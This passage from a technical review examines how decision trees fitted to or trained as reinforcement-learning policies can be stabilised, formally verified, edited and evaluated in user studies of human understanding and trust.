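Pruning by visits puts these parts of the tree at risk. Ringer and Tokic found that some seldom-visited nodes are crucial for reward, so their method tests the tree after each cut. The test protects a node only if the situation it handles comes up. If a danger appears in one episode in a thousand, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in 100 test episodes. The method would then cut the node that deals with it, because the cut would not lower the measured reward.

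Changing the data helps more than changing the measure. *ORCAID* groups the recorded states into clusters and draws new training states evenly from around the centres, so regions the agent visits constantly count no more than those it visits occasionally. Dmitruka and Freivalds left out the grid's calm periods. Even so, their tree briefly pushed one line to more than 120% of its limit in an episode it completed successfully. The simulator permits short overloads, so the high reward did not reflect the narrow margin.

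### Unstable splits and different reasons

A single new observation can change both the threshold and the feature that CART chooses. A lander usually slows as it nears the ground, so in a log of good landings, "height below 0.2" and "falling slower than 0.1" might pick out nearly the same records. CART's choice between them depends on the few records where they differ, and a second log could reverse it. The two trees would give the same action in almost every recorded state, but different actions for a craft that is low and falling fast.

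Many models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, a name that comes from Breiman, one of the inventors of CART. Vidal and Ferry (2026) explain the effect in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* and treat it as an opportunity, because one can choose the simplest or safest of the good models. It is mostly a problem for someone who wants to know why an agent acts as it does, since one can't tell from the log which of the equally good trees uses the same features as the agent.

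In the power-grid study, Dmitruka and Freivalds scrambled one feature at a time to see how much each model depended on it. The agent relied mainly on line loads, while the tree relied mainly on which parts of the grid were connected to each other, and its most important feature was the connection of a single element. An operator who reads that the agent switched because of this connection has a rule that usually predicts the action but probably doesn't identify the signal the agent uses. If the same connections occurred with very different loads, the tree and the agent could choose different actions.

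Refitting gives some protection. If we draw 20 new samples of episodes from the log and grow a tree on each, a feature at the top of 19 trees deserves more trust than one at the top of 11. Vidal and Ferry also review methods that search for the best possible tree instead of choosing splits greedily. These methods remove one source of arbitrary choices, but they don't help when several quite different trees are about equally good.

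### Choosing features that people can read

Even a small, stable tree is useless to a reader who doesn't know what its features mean. In the traffic study, Bewley and colleagues had the tree-growing procedure choose from 308 features that were all readable by construction. They defined eight basic operations, such as finding the next junction, finding the vehicle ahead, or subtracting one speed from another. They then chained up to six operations to make each feature, such as the gap between a car and the next vehicle in front of it.

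Bewley and colleagues recorded 11 vehicles on five small road networks and built a dataset of 125,000 examples. The drivers were two hand-written programs. One was a decision tree with 39 leaves and six features, so the correct tree was known. The researchers grew and pruned a tree using all 308 candidate features and compared it with a tree given the six correct features from the start. The two trees' accuracy differed by less than 0.25 percentage points, except at the heaviest levels of pruning. The other driver used a feedback controller that no finite tree can copy exactly, and accuracy levelled off at about 97.5%.

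The choice of candidate features mattered much more. Another set described the distance, direction, speed and heading of nearby vehicles but left out the junctions. Trees with these features were less accurate and drove very badly. Trees trained only on the smallest road network also failed on the others, while trees trained on the largest did well. These results all come from drivers whose rules people wrote in terms close to the candidate features, but a neural network might use quantities that no chain of eight operations produces.

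For the two Atari games, Qian and colleagues had to start from images, so a neural network compresses four successive frames into 16 numbers and the tree splits on those. One path in the MsPacman tree tests whether feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, and then chooses action 7. The rule is accurate, since 99.7% of the training examples at the end of this path have that action. But nobody knows what feature 13 stands for. It might respond to a ghost, a wall or a mixture of both. When Qian and colleagues had a language model put the path into words, its description only repeated that one feature was above its threshold and the others were below theirs.

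The tree also covers only the last step of the decision. The network still turns the picture into numbers, and a fault there, such as overlooking a ghost, would not appear as a wrong test in the tree. VIPER's tree for Pong avoided this by using the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle, which someone had to extract from the game first. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features' lack of clear meanings is a limitation, and they hope to name the features with models that link images to language. Their LunarLander trees don't have this problem because they use quantities such as vertical velocity.

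### Language-model agents

Language-model agents combine several of these difficulties. They often choose partly at random, their inputs are text, and, as *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes, they act on the whole history of their observations rather than on a complete current state. This history grows with every step, so a tree has no fixed list of features to split on. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that coding agents now work for hours or even days and leave records in unstructured language, which people struggle to interpret in large amounts.

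There is little evidence on trees fitted to the actions of black-box agents, and some of the closest work predicts only single decisions. In *Framing the Game* (2025), language models choose whether to cooperate or defect in short scenarios. Four features of each scenario, such as its topic and the order of the two options, predicted the choices significantly better than each model's overall rate of cooperation. The predictions come from XGBoost, a library best known for combining many small trees, so there is no single tree to read.

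A longer task may be no harder for a tree to represent if the agent hardly varies its behaviour. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five language models play a game in which six players each put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, everyone may lose their savings. Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share, about 2 units per round, whenever there was any risk. The study did not try to copy the models with trees, but a single leaf, "contribute 2", would probably match many of these moves, just as one leaf was enough for the agents that only ever chose one action. The game would also suit a tree unusually well because it has only three actions and its history is a short table of numbers, although a tree could use this history only through features that someone had built from it, such as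 the total so far.

Other work fits models to whole runs and predicts whether the agent will succeed, which is closer to estimating value than to copying the agent's policy. *EarlyEval* (2026) uses large collections of trees to predict success or failure from the first part of a run, so that a test can stop early. These models are fast, but they use too many trees and features (several hundred) to be readable. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) produces readable features. A language model marks which kinds of behaviour occur in each run, and a linear model relates these to failure. The paper finds that successful coding agents tend to check a proposed fix by running something before they change the code. A decision tree could use the same features, but it would inherit any mistakes in the marking.

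Some similar-sounding work has a different aim. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a language model writes a tree of rules that then controls the agent, so there is no record of behaviour to fit. The "trajectory tree" in *Atlas* (2026) maps the turns in one run, including paths the agent abandoned.

Another option is to simplify the agent. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a language model only a description of the current state and makes its choices deterministic. An ordinary tree could be fitted to such an agent, but it wouldn't apply to the same model working with its full history.

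A fair test of these trees would need agents whose true rules are known. *Pando* (2026) comes close by training language models to follow randomly chosen decision trees. Each true tree has up to four levels, and the model makes a yes-or-no decision from ten named fields, such as the estimated risk of an action. One could fit a new tree to the model's answers and check whether it uses the same fields as the true tree. *Pando* does not claim that the trained models store their rules as trees. Its tasks are also single decisions, so a good result would not show how well a tree can describe an agent that works through a long task.

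## Can a tree expose faults or prove an agent safe?

Reading a tree can lead someone to suspect a fault in an agent, and running the agent can confirm it. A proof is stronger than either because it covers every state in a permitted range, including states nobody has tried.

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, suspected and then confirmed a fault in a decision tree policy for DistShift, a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square without stepping into lava. The tree solved the task consistently, but its rules did little more than make the agent avoid lava and follow the wall by keeping an empty square on its left. During training, the goal had always been in the top right corner and the lava had never moved. When Marton and colleagues moved them, the agent got stuck. They then trained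 a new tree with random positions, and it solved the altered versions too.

Neural network agents failed in the same way, so moving the goal would have exposed the fault without a tree, but the tree gave a reason to try it. The tree's rules were also the agent's own. Bewley and Lawry's tree was only a surrogate for the lander's network, so the lopsided landings it showed remain a suspicion until someone tests the network itself.

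### Turning boxes into constraints

Trees suit proofs because each leaf is a short list of inequalities. Suppose a controller for the road has two leaves. If position is below 1.5, it chooses an acceleration of 0.001, and otherwise it chooses −0.001. At every time step t, one of these two lines must be true:

positionₜ < 1.5 and speedₜ₊₁ = speedₜ + 0.001

positionₜ ≥ 1.5 and speedₜ₊₁ = speedₜ − 0.001

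The road adds a rule of its own:

positionₜ₊₁ = positionₜ + speedₜ

To prove that the car never hits a wall, an engineer also writes down the permitted starts, say positions from 1.4 to 1.6 and speeds from −0.04 to 0.04. The last constraint is that the car hits a wall at some step, meaning its position is 0 or less, or 3 or more. A constraint solver then looks for numbers that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution describes a crash step by step. If the solver proves that there is no solution, no permitted start leads to a crash. The solver can cover infinitely many starts because it works with the inequalities instead of trying the starts one at a time.

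This controller is safe with a limit of 100 steps but unsafe without it. Each change in speed affects the position one step late, so a car that starts at position 1.5 with a speed of 0.04 gains another 0.002 every time it crosses the middle. It hits the left wall after about 700 steps. The 100-step proof would be correct, but an engineer who forgot about the limit could deploy a dangerous controller.

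### What Bastani and colleagues proved

Bastani and colleagues applied this approach to VIPER's trees in 2018. Their clearest success was a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent and the ball bounces without friction. The neural network and a 31-node tree copied from it both played perfectly in 50 test games. They then used the Z3 solver to check whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies again after each return, so the tree never loses.

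Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues could fix this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either fix, Z3 proved that the tree never loses.

| Property | Tree | Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never misses the ball in toy Pong | 31 nodes, before the fix | Proved after either fix, in under 5 seconds | The toy game's exact rules and a minimum vertical ball speed |
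| Keeps the pole up in cart-pole | 3 nodes | Proved in 1.5 seconds | Starts near upright, only 10 steps, linear approximation of the physics |
| Brings the pole to rest upright | 3 nodes, with formulas in the leaves | Proved for a small region in 3.9 seconds | More detailed polynomial approximation of the physics |
| Keeps its action under small input errors in Atari Pong | 769 nodes | Measured at 5 states, in under 3 seconds each | No model of the game |

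The cart-pole safety proof covers only the first 10 steps of an episode that can last 200. Neither the original network nor its tree met the harder requirement of coming to rest upright. Both still earned perfect rewards because the reward only requires that the pole not fall. Bastani and colleagues had to train another tree, this time on a classical controller designed for stability.

The tree for Atari Pong couldn't be proved never to lose, because no equations for the game were available. The test instead measured how far all the features could change at once without changing the tree's action. The limits ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 across five states. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds to do a similar calculation on a network for four of those states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. That network was trained separately from the one behind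 the tree, so the results compare only how long checking takes and don't show which policy is safer. This kind of robustness is also a weak property, since a tree that always chose the same bad action would be perfectly robust.

### One disagreeing state

Even if a tree never crashes and closely resembles the agent, the agent may still crash, because a single state where it acts differently from the tree can be enough to cause a crash.

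Suppose the tree and the agent choose the same action in 9,999 of 10,000 states. They differ only when the car is at position 2.78 with a speed of 0.02. The tree brakes, and the car stops at 2.99. The agent accelerates for one step and then brakes. By then the car is at 2.80 with a speed of 0.021, so it needs 0.231 of road to stop and has only 0.2. The agent therefore crashes, even though the proof about the tree is still correct.

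Even if the tree and the agent agreed in all 10,000 logged states, a safety proof for the tree wouldn't prove the agent safe, because the car can reach states outside the log. The agent may also lack a fault found in the tree. In toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues report that the original network did not have the fault that Z3 found in the tree, but that they have no way of knowing whether it has others.

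### Bounding the disagreement or deploying the tree

One repair is to show that the agent's actions stay close to the tree's in every permitted state, then prove that the tree would be safe even with errors of that size. Suppose an agent can choose any acceleration between −0.001 and 0.001, and never differs from the tree by more than 0.0001. When the tree brakes fully, the agent might brake at only 0.0009. For a car moving at 0.04, this would increase the stopping distance from 0.80 to about 0.89. The engineer can allow for this by giving the solver a range of accelerations for each leaf. If the agent can only accelerate or brake, there are no small errors, and it has to match the tree wherever the wrong choice could be fatal.

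The hard part is bounding the disagreement between the tree and the agent. If an engineer queries the agent in 10,000 randomly chosen states and finds no disagreement, the rate of disagreement is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. But the states where a mistake causes a crash could be rarer than that. A bound that holds in every state requires the network's weights and a tool like Reluplex, which means doing the slow calculation that the tree was supposed to avoid. The tree might still help by dividing the work into one check per leaf.

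Vidal and Ferry list compressing a model without changing its behaviour as one of the problems that mathematical optimisation can address. If someone could compress an agent into a tree this way, every proof about the tree would hold for the agent, but an observer with only a log could not do this compression.

The other repair is to let the tree control the car, as Bastani and colleagues intended. The proof then applies to the program that is driving. However, the tree may achieve a lower return than the network it was distilled from, and the proof still depends on the model of the environment. If ice halves the effect of braking, the constraints no longer describe the road. Letting the network drive but overriding it whenever it disagrees with the tree produces exactly the same actions as deploying the tree.

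### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Applied to agents, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A surrogate must be wrong about the agent somewhere. If it never were, it could replace the agent.
2. When the stakes are high, a wrong explanation can do serious harm, and the reader usually can't tell which explanations are wrong.
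3. For many tasks, an interpretable policy can perform about as well as a black box.
4. People can find such a policy with reasonable effort.
5. They should therefore use that policy.

The car at position 2.78 shows why even a very accurate surrogate can be dangerous. Vidal and Ferry warn that explanations produced after training can also be unstable and open to manipulation. They quote Rudin and colleagues, who wrote in a later paper that "understandable models have understandable flaws". For example, the DistShift agent's missing rules were visible in the tree.

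The claim that a good interpretable policy exists rests partly on the Rashomon effect, in which many models perform about equally well on a task, so a simple one may be among them. The effect doesn't guarantee a simple model for any particular task, and finding one can be very difficult even if it exists. According to *SPOT*, Rudin called optimising models such as decision trees the foremost challenge in interpretable machine learning.

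One reply is that some observers, such as regulators and accident investigators, can't replace a manufacturer's network with a tree, so advice about which policy to use doesn't help them. The warning about surrogates still applies to them, but they can respond by using the tree to form suspicions and then testing those on the agent.

Another reply is that small trees may perform worse. Marton and colleagues' directly trained trees averaged −57 on LunarLander, while a neural network averaged 241. This is strong evidence against assuming that good small trees are easy to find, but it doesn't show that none exist. On the continuous version of the task, though, Ringer and Tokic's pruned tree with 32 leaves averaged 206.

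Results also vary widely by task. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that trees with 64 nodes matched or beat their neural networks on six of eight Atari games but failed on two simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper. An engineer therefore has to test Rudin's third premise on each task.

### Training a tree by gradient descent

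A small tree trained to copy a network can waste its few leaves on choices that hardly affect the reward. The best tree of that size might behave quite differently from the network, so it makes sense to train the tree directly on reward.

Neural networks learn through many small adjustments to their weights. An ordinary tree is hard to train this way because a small change in a threshold usually changes no actions, but occasionally changes one abruptly. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by training a soft tree, then converting it to an ordinary one by keeping only the feature with the largest weight at each node and only one action at each leaf.

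The conversion can change what the tree does. Suppose a node tests whether 0.6 × speed + 0.5 × position is above 0.55, with both features scaled from 0 to 1. Keeping only speed and dividing the threshold by 0.6 gives the test "speed above 0.92". A car with a speed of 0.5 and a position of 0.9 passes the original test, with a sum of 0.75, but fails the new one.

Silva and colleagues reported that their converted trees earned up to seven times the average reward of a tree trained in batches. Marton and colleagues' later tests were much less favourable to conversion. Their own method, SYMPOL, avoids it. The tree makes hard yes-or-no decisions throughout training, and only the calculation of how to adjust it treats those decisions as if they were smooth. The tree that comes out of training is therefore the one that earned the rewards. The table gives average rewards over 25 test episodes:

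| Task | Soft tree | Soft tree after conversion | Tree copied from a network | SYMPOL | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 128 | 476 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | −75 | −80 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −124 | −221 | −150 | −57 | 241 |
| MountainCar, continuous | −4 | −10 | 96 | 94 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −854 | −323 | −191 |

The SYMPOL trees averaged about 50 nodes after pruning, while the copied trees in the table averaged about 292, so size doesn't explain SYMPOL's advantage on LunarLander and Pendulum. Trees did better still in grid worlds, where the features are categories such as "lava ahead". In one grid world, SYMPOL scored 0.95 and the neural network scored 0.76.

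The copied trees came from a simpler method than VIPER, but Marton and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly for small trees, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats this result. Kohler and colleagues also found no advantage from VIPER's weighting on Atari Pong when the trees had the same number of nodes. This contradicts the large reduction in nodes that Bastani and colleagues reported in 2018. Kohler and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from their slanted splits or from their limiting the number of leaves instead of the depth.

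### Searching for the best tree

Gradient descent can produce a mediocre tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) presents OMDT, a method that instead searches for the tree with the highest expected return at a given size. OMDT writes the task as one optimisation problem. Some variables describe how often the agent visits each state and takes each action, and others describe the tree, including which feature each node tests. Constraints make the agent's actions match the tree's.

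An exact search requires the probability of every transition, so it works only for a known task with a finite number of states. It also becomes slow as that number grows. According to *SPOT*, OMDT was practical for tasks with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states, but on tic-tac-toe it took hours to outperform VIPER.

*SPOT*, published in 2025, breaks the problem into smaller ones:

1. Start with a random policy and calculate the value of every state under it.
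2. Use these values to calculate how good each action would be in each state.
3. Search for the tree whose actions have the highest total score over all states.
4. Calculate the values under the new tree, and repeat.
5. At the end, keep the best tree from any round.

With the values fixed in step 2, the score of an action in one state no longer depends on what the tree does in other states. The states are linked only because they share a tree. The search divides the possible trees into groups and calculates an upper limit on each group's score by using, for each state, the tree in the group that scores best there. If a group's limit is 90 and the search has already found a tree that scores 95, it can discard the whole group. These calculations can run in parallel.

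On one task, a network protocol called firewire, a commercial solver took 11,528 seconds to finish one round, while the new search took 16 seconds on ten processor cores. On two of the nine tasks, no method finished a round within the limit of about four hours.

In the main comparison, each method had an hour to find a tree of depth 3, which has at most eight leaves. "Warm start" means the search began from a tree OMDT had found in five minutes. Returns are normalised, and higher is better.

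| Task | States | OMDT | SPOT | SPOT with warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sys_ad_1 | 256 | 0.941 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| sys_ad_2 | 256 | 0.774 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| tic_vs_ran | 2,424 | −1.014 | −1.008 | −1.016 |
| tiger_vs_ant | 625 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.653 |
| csma_2_2 | 1,038 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0029 |
| csma_2_4 | 7,958 | −0.0116 | −0.0117 | 0.0001 |
| firewire | 4,093 | 0.049 | −0.010 | 0.638 |
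| wlan0 | 2,954 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| wlan1 | 6,825 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

At this depth, the warm-started version beat OMDT on five tasks, tied on one and lost on three, which does not support the paper's claim that it "consistently outperforms" OMDT. Some of the percentages are also misleading. The reported 506% gain on csma_2_2 is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029, although the gain on firewire is real and large.

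At depth 4 the warm-started version did better on seven tasks, tied on one and did worse on one. OMDT's score on wlan1 fell from 0.987 at depth 3 to 0.377 at depth 4. Every tree allowed at depth 3 is also allowed at depth 4, so the best score can't fall with the added depth, and the search must have run out of time.

*SPOT* guarantees the best tree overall only if a tree of the chosen size can represent an optimal policy, and an engineer usually won't know whether one can. In the experiments, each round also had a five-minute limit and could change only a random selection of the tree's settings, about half on average. The results show that the method is useful for finding good small trees, but they don't prove that better ones don't exist.

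### Correcting a tree by editing it

Once a tree controls the agent, an engineer can sometimes correct it by hand. Kohler and colleagues make this easier by turning trees into short Python programs. They train the trees to imitate neural networks and allow each test to use either one feature or the difference between two, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's height. A test on a difference creates a slanted decision boundary but is still easy to read.

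In the Atari game Seaquest, the player commands a submarine and has to rescue divers. The game gives points for killing enemies but none for each diver collected, so neither the network nor its tree learned to bring divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line to the top of a 32-node program that makes the submarine go up when it has a diver. The share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. But the new line overrides everything below it, including any rules for avoiding enemies, so an engineer would also want to check the rest of the submarine's behaviour.

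The fault in Pong was less obvious. One of the program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The two heights were 99.9% correlated, so the mistake made almost no difference in the normal game, but it mattered in a modified version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. After Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's, the program played the normal game as well as before and no longer did worse in the modified one.

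They also used editing to get around a limit on what a small tree can learn. No tree with up to 64 nodes could match the network at Tennis, where the player changes sides of the net. Two programs of 32 nodes, one for each side, did better together than a single program of 32 or 64 nodes.

All of these edits changed the program but not the original network, so anyone still running the network would have to switch to the program or retrain to get the fixes. Kohler and colleagues tested their edits by playing the games, whereas Bastani and colleagues did a new proof after editing the toy Pong tree. A proof is preferable when the environment's equations are available, because a new rule can easily introduce a new fault.

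### Trees for the reward

The fault in Seaquest was in the reward before training began. A tree can make the reward readable. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn a reward tree from people's preferences between pairs of recorded episodes, then train the agent on the rewards the tree predicts. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes reward trees as a compromise between linear models, which can express too little, and neural networks, which are too complex to interpret.

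*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) gives each episode a score so that preferred episodes score higher, then divides the score equally among the episode's steps. Each leaf predicts the average for the steps inside it. For example, if two 10-step episodes score −10 and −40, each step in the first counts as −1 and each step in the second as −4. A leaf that holds six steps from the first and two from the second predicts (6 × (−1) + 2 × (−4)) / 8, or −1.75. The method chooses splits that let the tree predict more of the preferences correctly.

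They tested this on three simulated flying tasks, with 1,000 preferences over 200 flights for each. Agents trained with reward trees typically lost 12%, 4% and 5% of the performance gap between an agent trained on the true reward and one that acts at random. With neural network rewards, the loss was close to zero on all three tasks. The preferences came from a program that applied a known reward formula, so these results don't show how well the method works with real people. Performance held up until about 20% of the preferences were wrong.

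The best tree for one task, chasing another aircraft, had only 17 leaves, and reading it revealed several mistakes. The ideal distance from the other aircraft was 20, but the tree's lowest threshold for distance was 43.3. The tree also used features that the true reward did not. One leaf gave a high reward to a position far from the other aircraft based on a single time step, which Bewley and colleagues could trace to one flight. An engineer could correct faults like these before training an agent on the tree's reward.

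A readable reward doesn't make the finished agent readable, or guarantee that the agent will do what earns a high reward. The same tree had correctly learned to give a low reward below an altitude of 50, but the agent still flew below that altitude in eight of 500 flights.

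## Do people understand these trees, and is their trust justified?

A tree can help a person understand its rules, predict the agent's actions, do a job better, or judge when to rely on the agent and when to step in. A tree that helps with one of these may not help with the others, so it matters which one a user study measures.

For example, the road tree predicts braking for a car at position 1.15 with a speed of 0.046, even if the agent would still accelerate there, so a person can read the tree correctly and still mispredict the agent.

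A tree can often choose different actions from the agent it was fitted to. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) fitted a tree to an agent that plays the Atari game RoadRunner. The tree scored slightly higher than the agent, but the two chose the same action in only 54.7% of states. Someone who followed the tree correctly would therefore mispredict the agent almost half the time.

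### Following a tree for Ms. Pac-Man

For *ReShap*, Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out which action a decision tree would choose in MsPacman. The task follows a protocol that Kohler and colleagues proposed in 2025. Each participant answered four questions, with these feature values:

| Question | Feature 2 | Feature 4 | Feature 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,909.6 | 2,007.8 | 15,111.7 |
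| 2 | 6,187.5 | 765.0 | 6,892.5 |
| 3 | 4,254.2 | 1,093.9 | 24,553.4 |
| 4 | 8,804.4 | 0 | 21,856.0 |

Qian and colleagues recorded participants' answers and response times. After the fourth question, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 (would not rely on its decisions at all) to 5 (would fully rely on them). The results appear as charts, and the text gives no average accuracy, time or rating and no statistical test. Qian and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust".

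That conclusion is hard to support with this design. The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's action, regardless of what the original agent did. A participant could therefore get every question right by comparing numbers, without knowing what feature 12 stands for or what the agent would do. The study also had no comparison group. Qian and colleagues tested one tree for one game and left out the logistic and linear regression surrogates they had built, so the study can't show that trees are easier to follow than the alternatives. They acknowledge this narrow scope as a limitation.

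It is also unclear which tree the participants saw. The tree published in *ReShap* first tests feature 13, but none of the questions gives a value for feature 13. The questions fit the tree in the 2025 preprint much better. That tree first tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.3. In question 2 it is, and two more tests, on features 4 and 2, lead to action 7. In the other three questions, feature 12 is above 14,173.3, so the opposite branch applies.

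If the participants used the older tree, their answers and ratings don't apply to the newer one, because Qian and colleagues built the older tree from far less data. They grouped states by how much each feature contributed to the agent's choice, then looked for one state on the border between each pair of groups. Nine actions gave 36 pairs, so they had 36 states to train on, while a single leaf of the 2026 tree holds 76,141 states. The preprint also describes a user study of the same design, with 30 participants who had training in reinforcement learning.

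### Predicting a car from a video

An older study, *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021), came closer to testing whether people can predict an agent. The 231 participants, recruited online, watched four eight-second clips of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. After each clip, they predicted which of five things the car would do next and rated their confidence. They then repeated the tasks with an explanation of the car's policy.

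Each participant received one of four explanations at random: a decision tree, a written description of the tree, a simplified and indented version of that description, or a program of if-else statements. To use their explanation, participants had to judge for themselves where the other cars were. This is harder than looking up a feature value on a question sheet, and more like what a passenger or safety driver would do.

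Tambwekar and colleagues also calculated a score that takes confidence into account. A correct answer adds the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and a wrong answer subtracts it. The score is the total with the explanation minus the total without it. For example, someone who was wrong with a confidence of 0.6 and then right with a confidence of 0.8 gains 1.4 points on that question. Over four questions, the score can range from −8 to 8.

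| Measure | Tree compared with simplified text |
|---|---|
| Correct predictions with the explanation, out of 4 | Tree better by about 1.3 |
| Score including confidence | Tree better by about 2.5 |
| Rated usefulness | Text better |
| Score among people with little computer science experience | Text better |

All four differences were statistically significant. The first two come from a regression that also accounts for participants' backgrounds. Participants made better predictions with the tree but considered the simplified text more useful, so asking them which explanation they preferred would have favoured the one that helped them less. The last row matters as much in practice. An engineer might reasonably choose the tree for colleagues and the text for passengers.

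The tree in this study was the car's actual policy, so anyone who followed it and judged the traffic correctly would predict the car correctly. With a surrogate, the same person would sometimes be wrong. The tree was also small, with at most seven tests and eight leaves, because the form people had used to write such trees had only fifteen boxes. The results are good evidence that a small, exact tree can help people predict an agent, but they don't show how people would do with a large or inaccurate one.

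### Better understanding, worse predictions

Studies of other explanations also show why researchers have to measure each outcome separately. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested 124 people on an agent that plays a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, which highlight what the agent focuses on, another saw bars showing which types of reward it expected, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group, as measured by a score for participants' mental models.

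Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, report that combining the two explanations demanded disproportionate mental effort. In some situations, people who saw both predicted the agent's next action worse than any other group. A tree that displays actions, values and movements together could cause the same problem, although these studies didn't test one.

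An explanation may also help people a lot in recognising how an agent behaves but very little in predicting whether it will succeed. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), participants watched recordings of an agent that started in one room, then answered questions about the agent starting in another. One group had to pick out the behaviour that matched the agent they had seen. Their accuracy was 36% with examples from counterfactual states and 4% with random examples. In another task, predicting whether the agent would reach its goal, accuracy was 69% and 63%, respectively. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only ten people in the first task and about twenty in the second.

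For a tree on the road, the equivalent would be to ask separately whether the car will brake and whether it will crash.

### Does a smaller tree mean better understanding?

Many papers measure tree size instead of testing people. According to *Conservative Q-Improvement* (2019), which presents a way to learn tree policies, a reasonably sized tree with labelled attributes lets a person understand a policy without watching it run. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes that work for including no human experiments, which leaves it unclear to what extent people find tree policies easier to interpret. It makes the same criticism of Topin and Veloso's abstract policy graphs.

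Counting leaves is easy and repeatable, but how well the count reflects a tree's difficulty depends on what the reader wants to know. To find out what the agent does in one state, a reader follows a single path, which takes three comparisons in a balanced tree with eight leaves and ten in one with 1,024. The larger tree has 128 times as many leaves but needs only about three times as many comparisons. If a reader gets each comparison right 98% of the time, the chance of making no mistakes is 94% in the smaller tree and 82% in the larger.

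Other questions require reading much more of the tree, so a tree that is easy to look things up in can still be almost impossible to understand as a whole. A reader may have to check every braking leaf to find the smallest change that would make the car brake, or every accelerating leaf to find all the situations in which the agent accelerates toward a wall. For such questions, the number of leaves is a fairer measure of difficulty.

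Narayanan and colleagues' 2022 maze study was a small test of how tree size affects people's accuracy. Participants who had passed the practice questions were not clearly less accurate with complete trees of nine or ten leaves than with trees half that size. But ten leaves is still very few, so we can't tell from this study how people would cope with the 32 leaves of Ringer and Tokic's pruned lander tree, let alone the 450 of Bewley and Lawry's.

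The way a policy is presented affects how easy it is to use, even when its size stays the same. The if-else program in Tambwekar and colleagues' study encoded the same logic as the tree, so both would score the same on a count of leaves. Participants rated the tree significantly easier to use. One called the program "functionally useless" for the task, and another complained that it made them doubt their first choice. Kohler and colleagues' short Python programs may therefore suit engineers who want to edit a policy but explain it poorly to anyone else.

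Leaf counts also don't reflect what the features mean. A person can follow the three comparisons on Qian and colleagues' published MsPacman path in seconds and still learn nothing about ghosts or walls.

### Trusting the agent in the right places

More trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it, and an agent may deserve it in some situations but not in others. Suppose a car approaches a wall 100 times, 80 times on a dry road and 20 times on ice. The agent crashes in 1% of dry approaches and 50% of icy ones. A person who takes over crashes in 2% of dry approaches and 10% of icy ones. Three people could supervise the agent as follows:

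| When the person takes over | Approaches left to the agent | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 10.8 |
| In 20 approaches chosen at random | 80 | 9.4 |
| In the 20 approaches on ice | 80 | 2.8 |

The last two people leave the same number of approaches to the agent, and both might rate their trust as 4 out of 5, but one has more than three times as many crashes as the other. A single rating like the one in *ReShap* can't distinguish between them. Qian and colleagues describe a second task in which participants compare clips of the agent and the tree, but even a separate rating for each wouldn't show whether people knew where each one fails.

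A single short video can also affect people's opinions of an agent. Tambwekar and colleagues began their study by showing participants a one-minute video in which the car either crashed or reached the finish line. Although the same policy produced both videos, participants who saw the car finish had a significantly better attitude toward the system. The video had no significant effect on the other measures, including trust.

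A small 2025 study by Zhang, Guo and colleagues suggests that people can't spot a language model's hallucinations. If so, a language model's fluent explanation of a tree could increase trust in an agent even when the explanation is wrong.

### Judging whether an update helped

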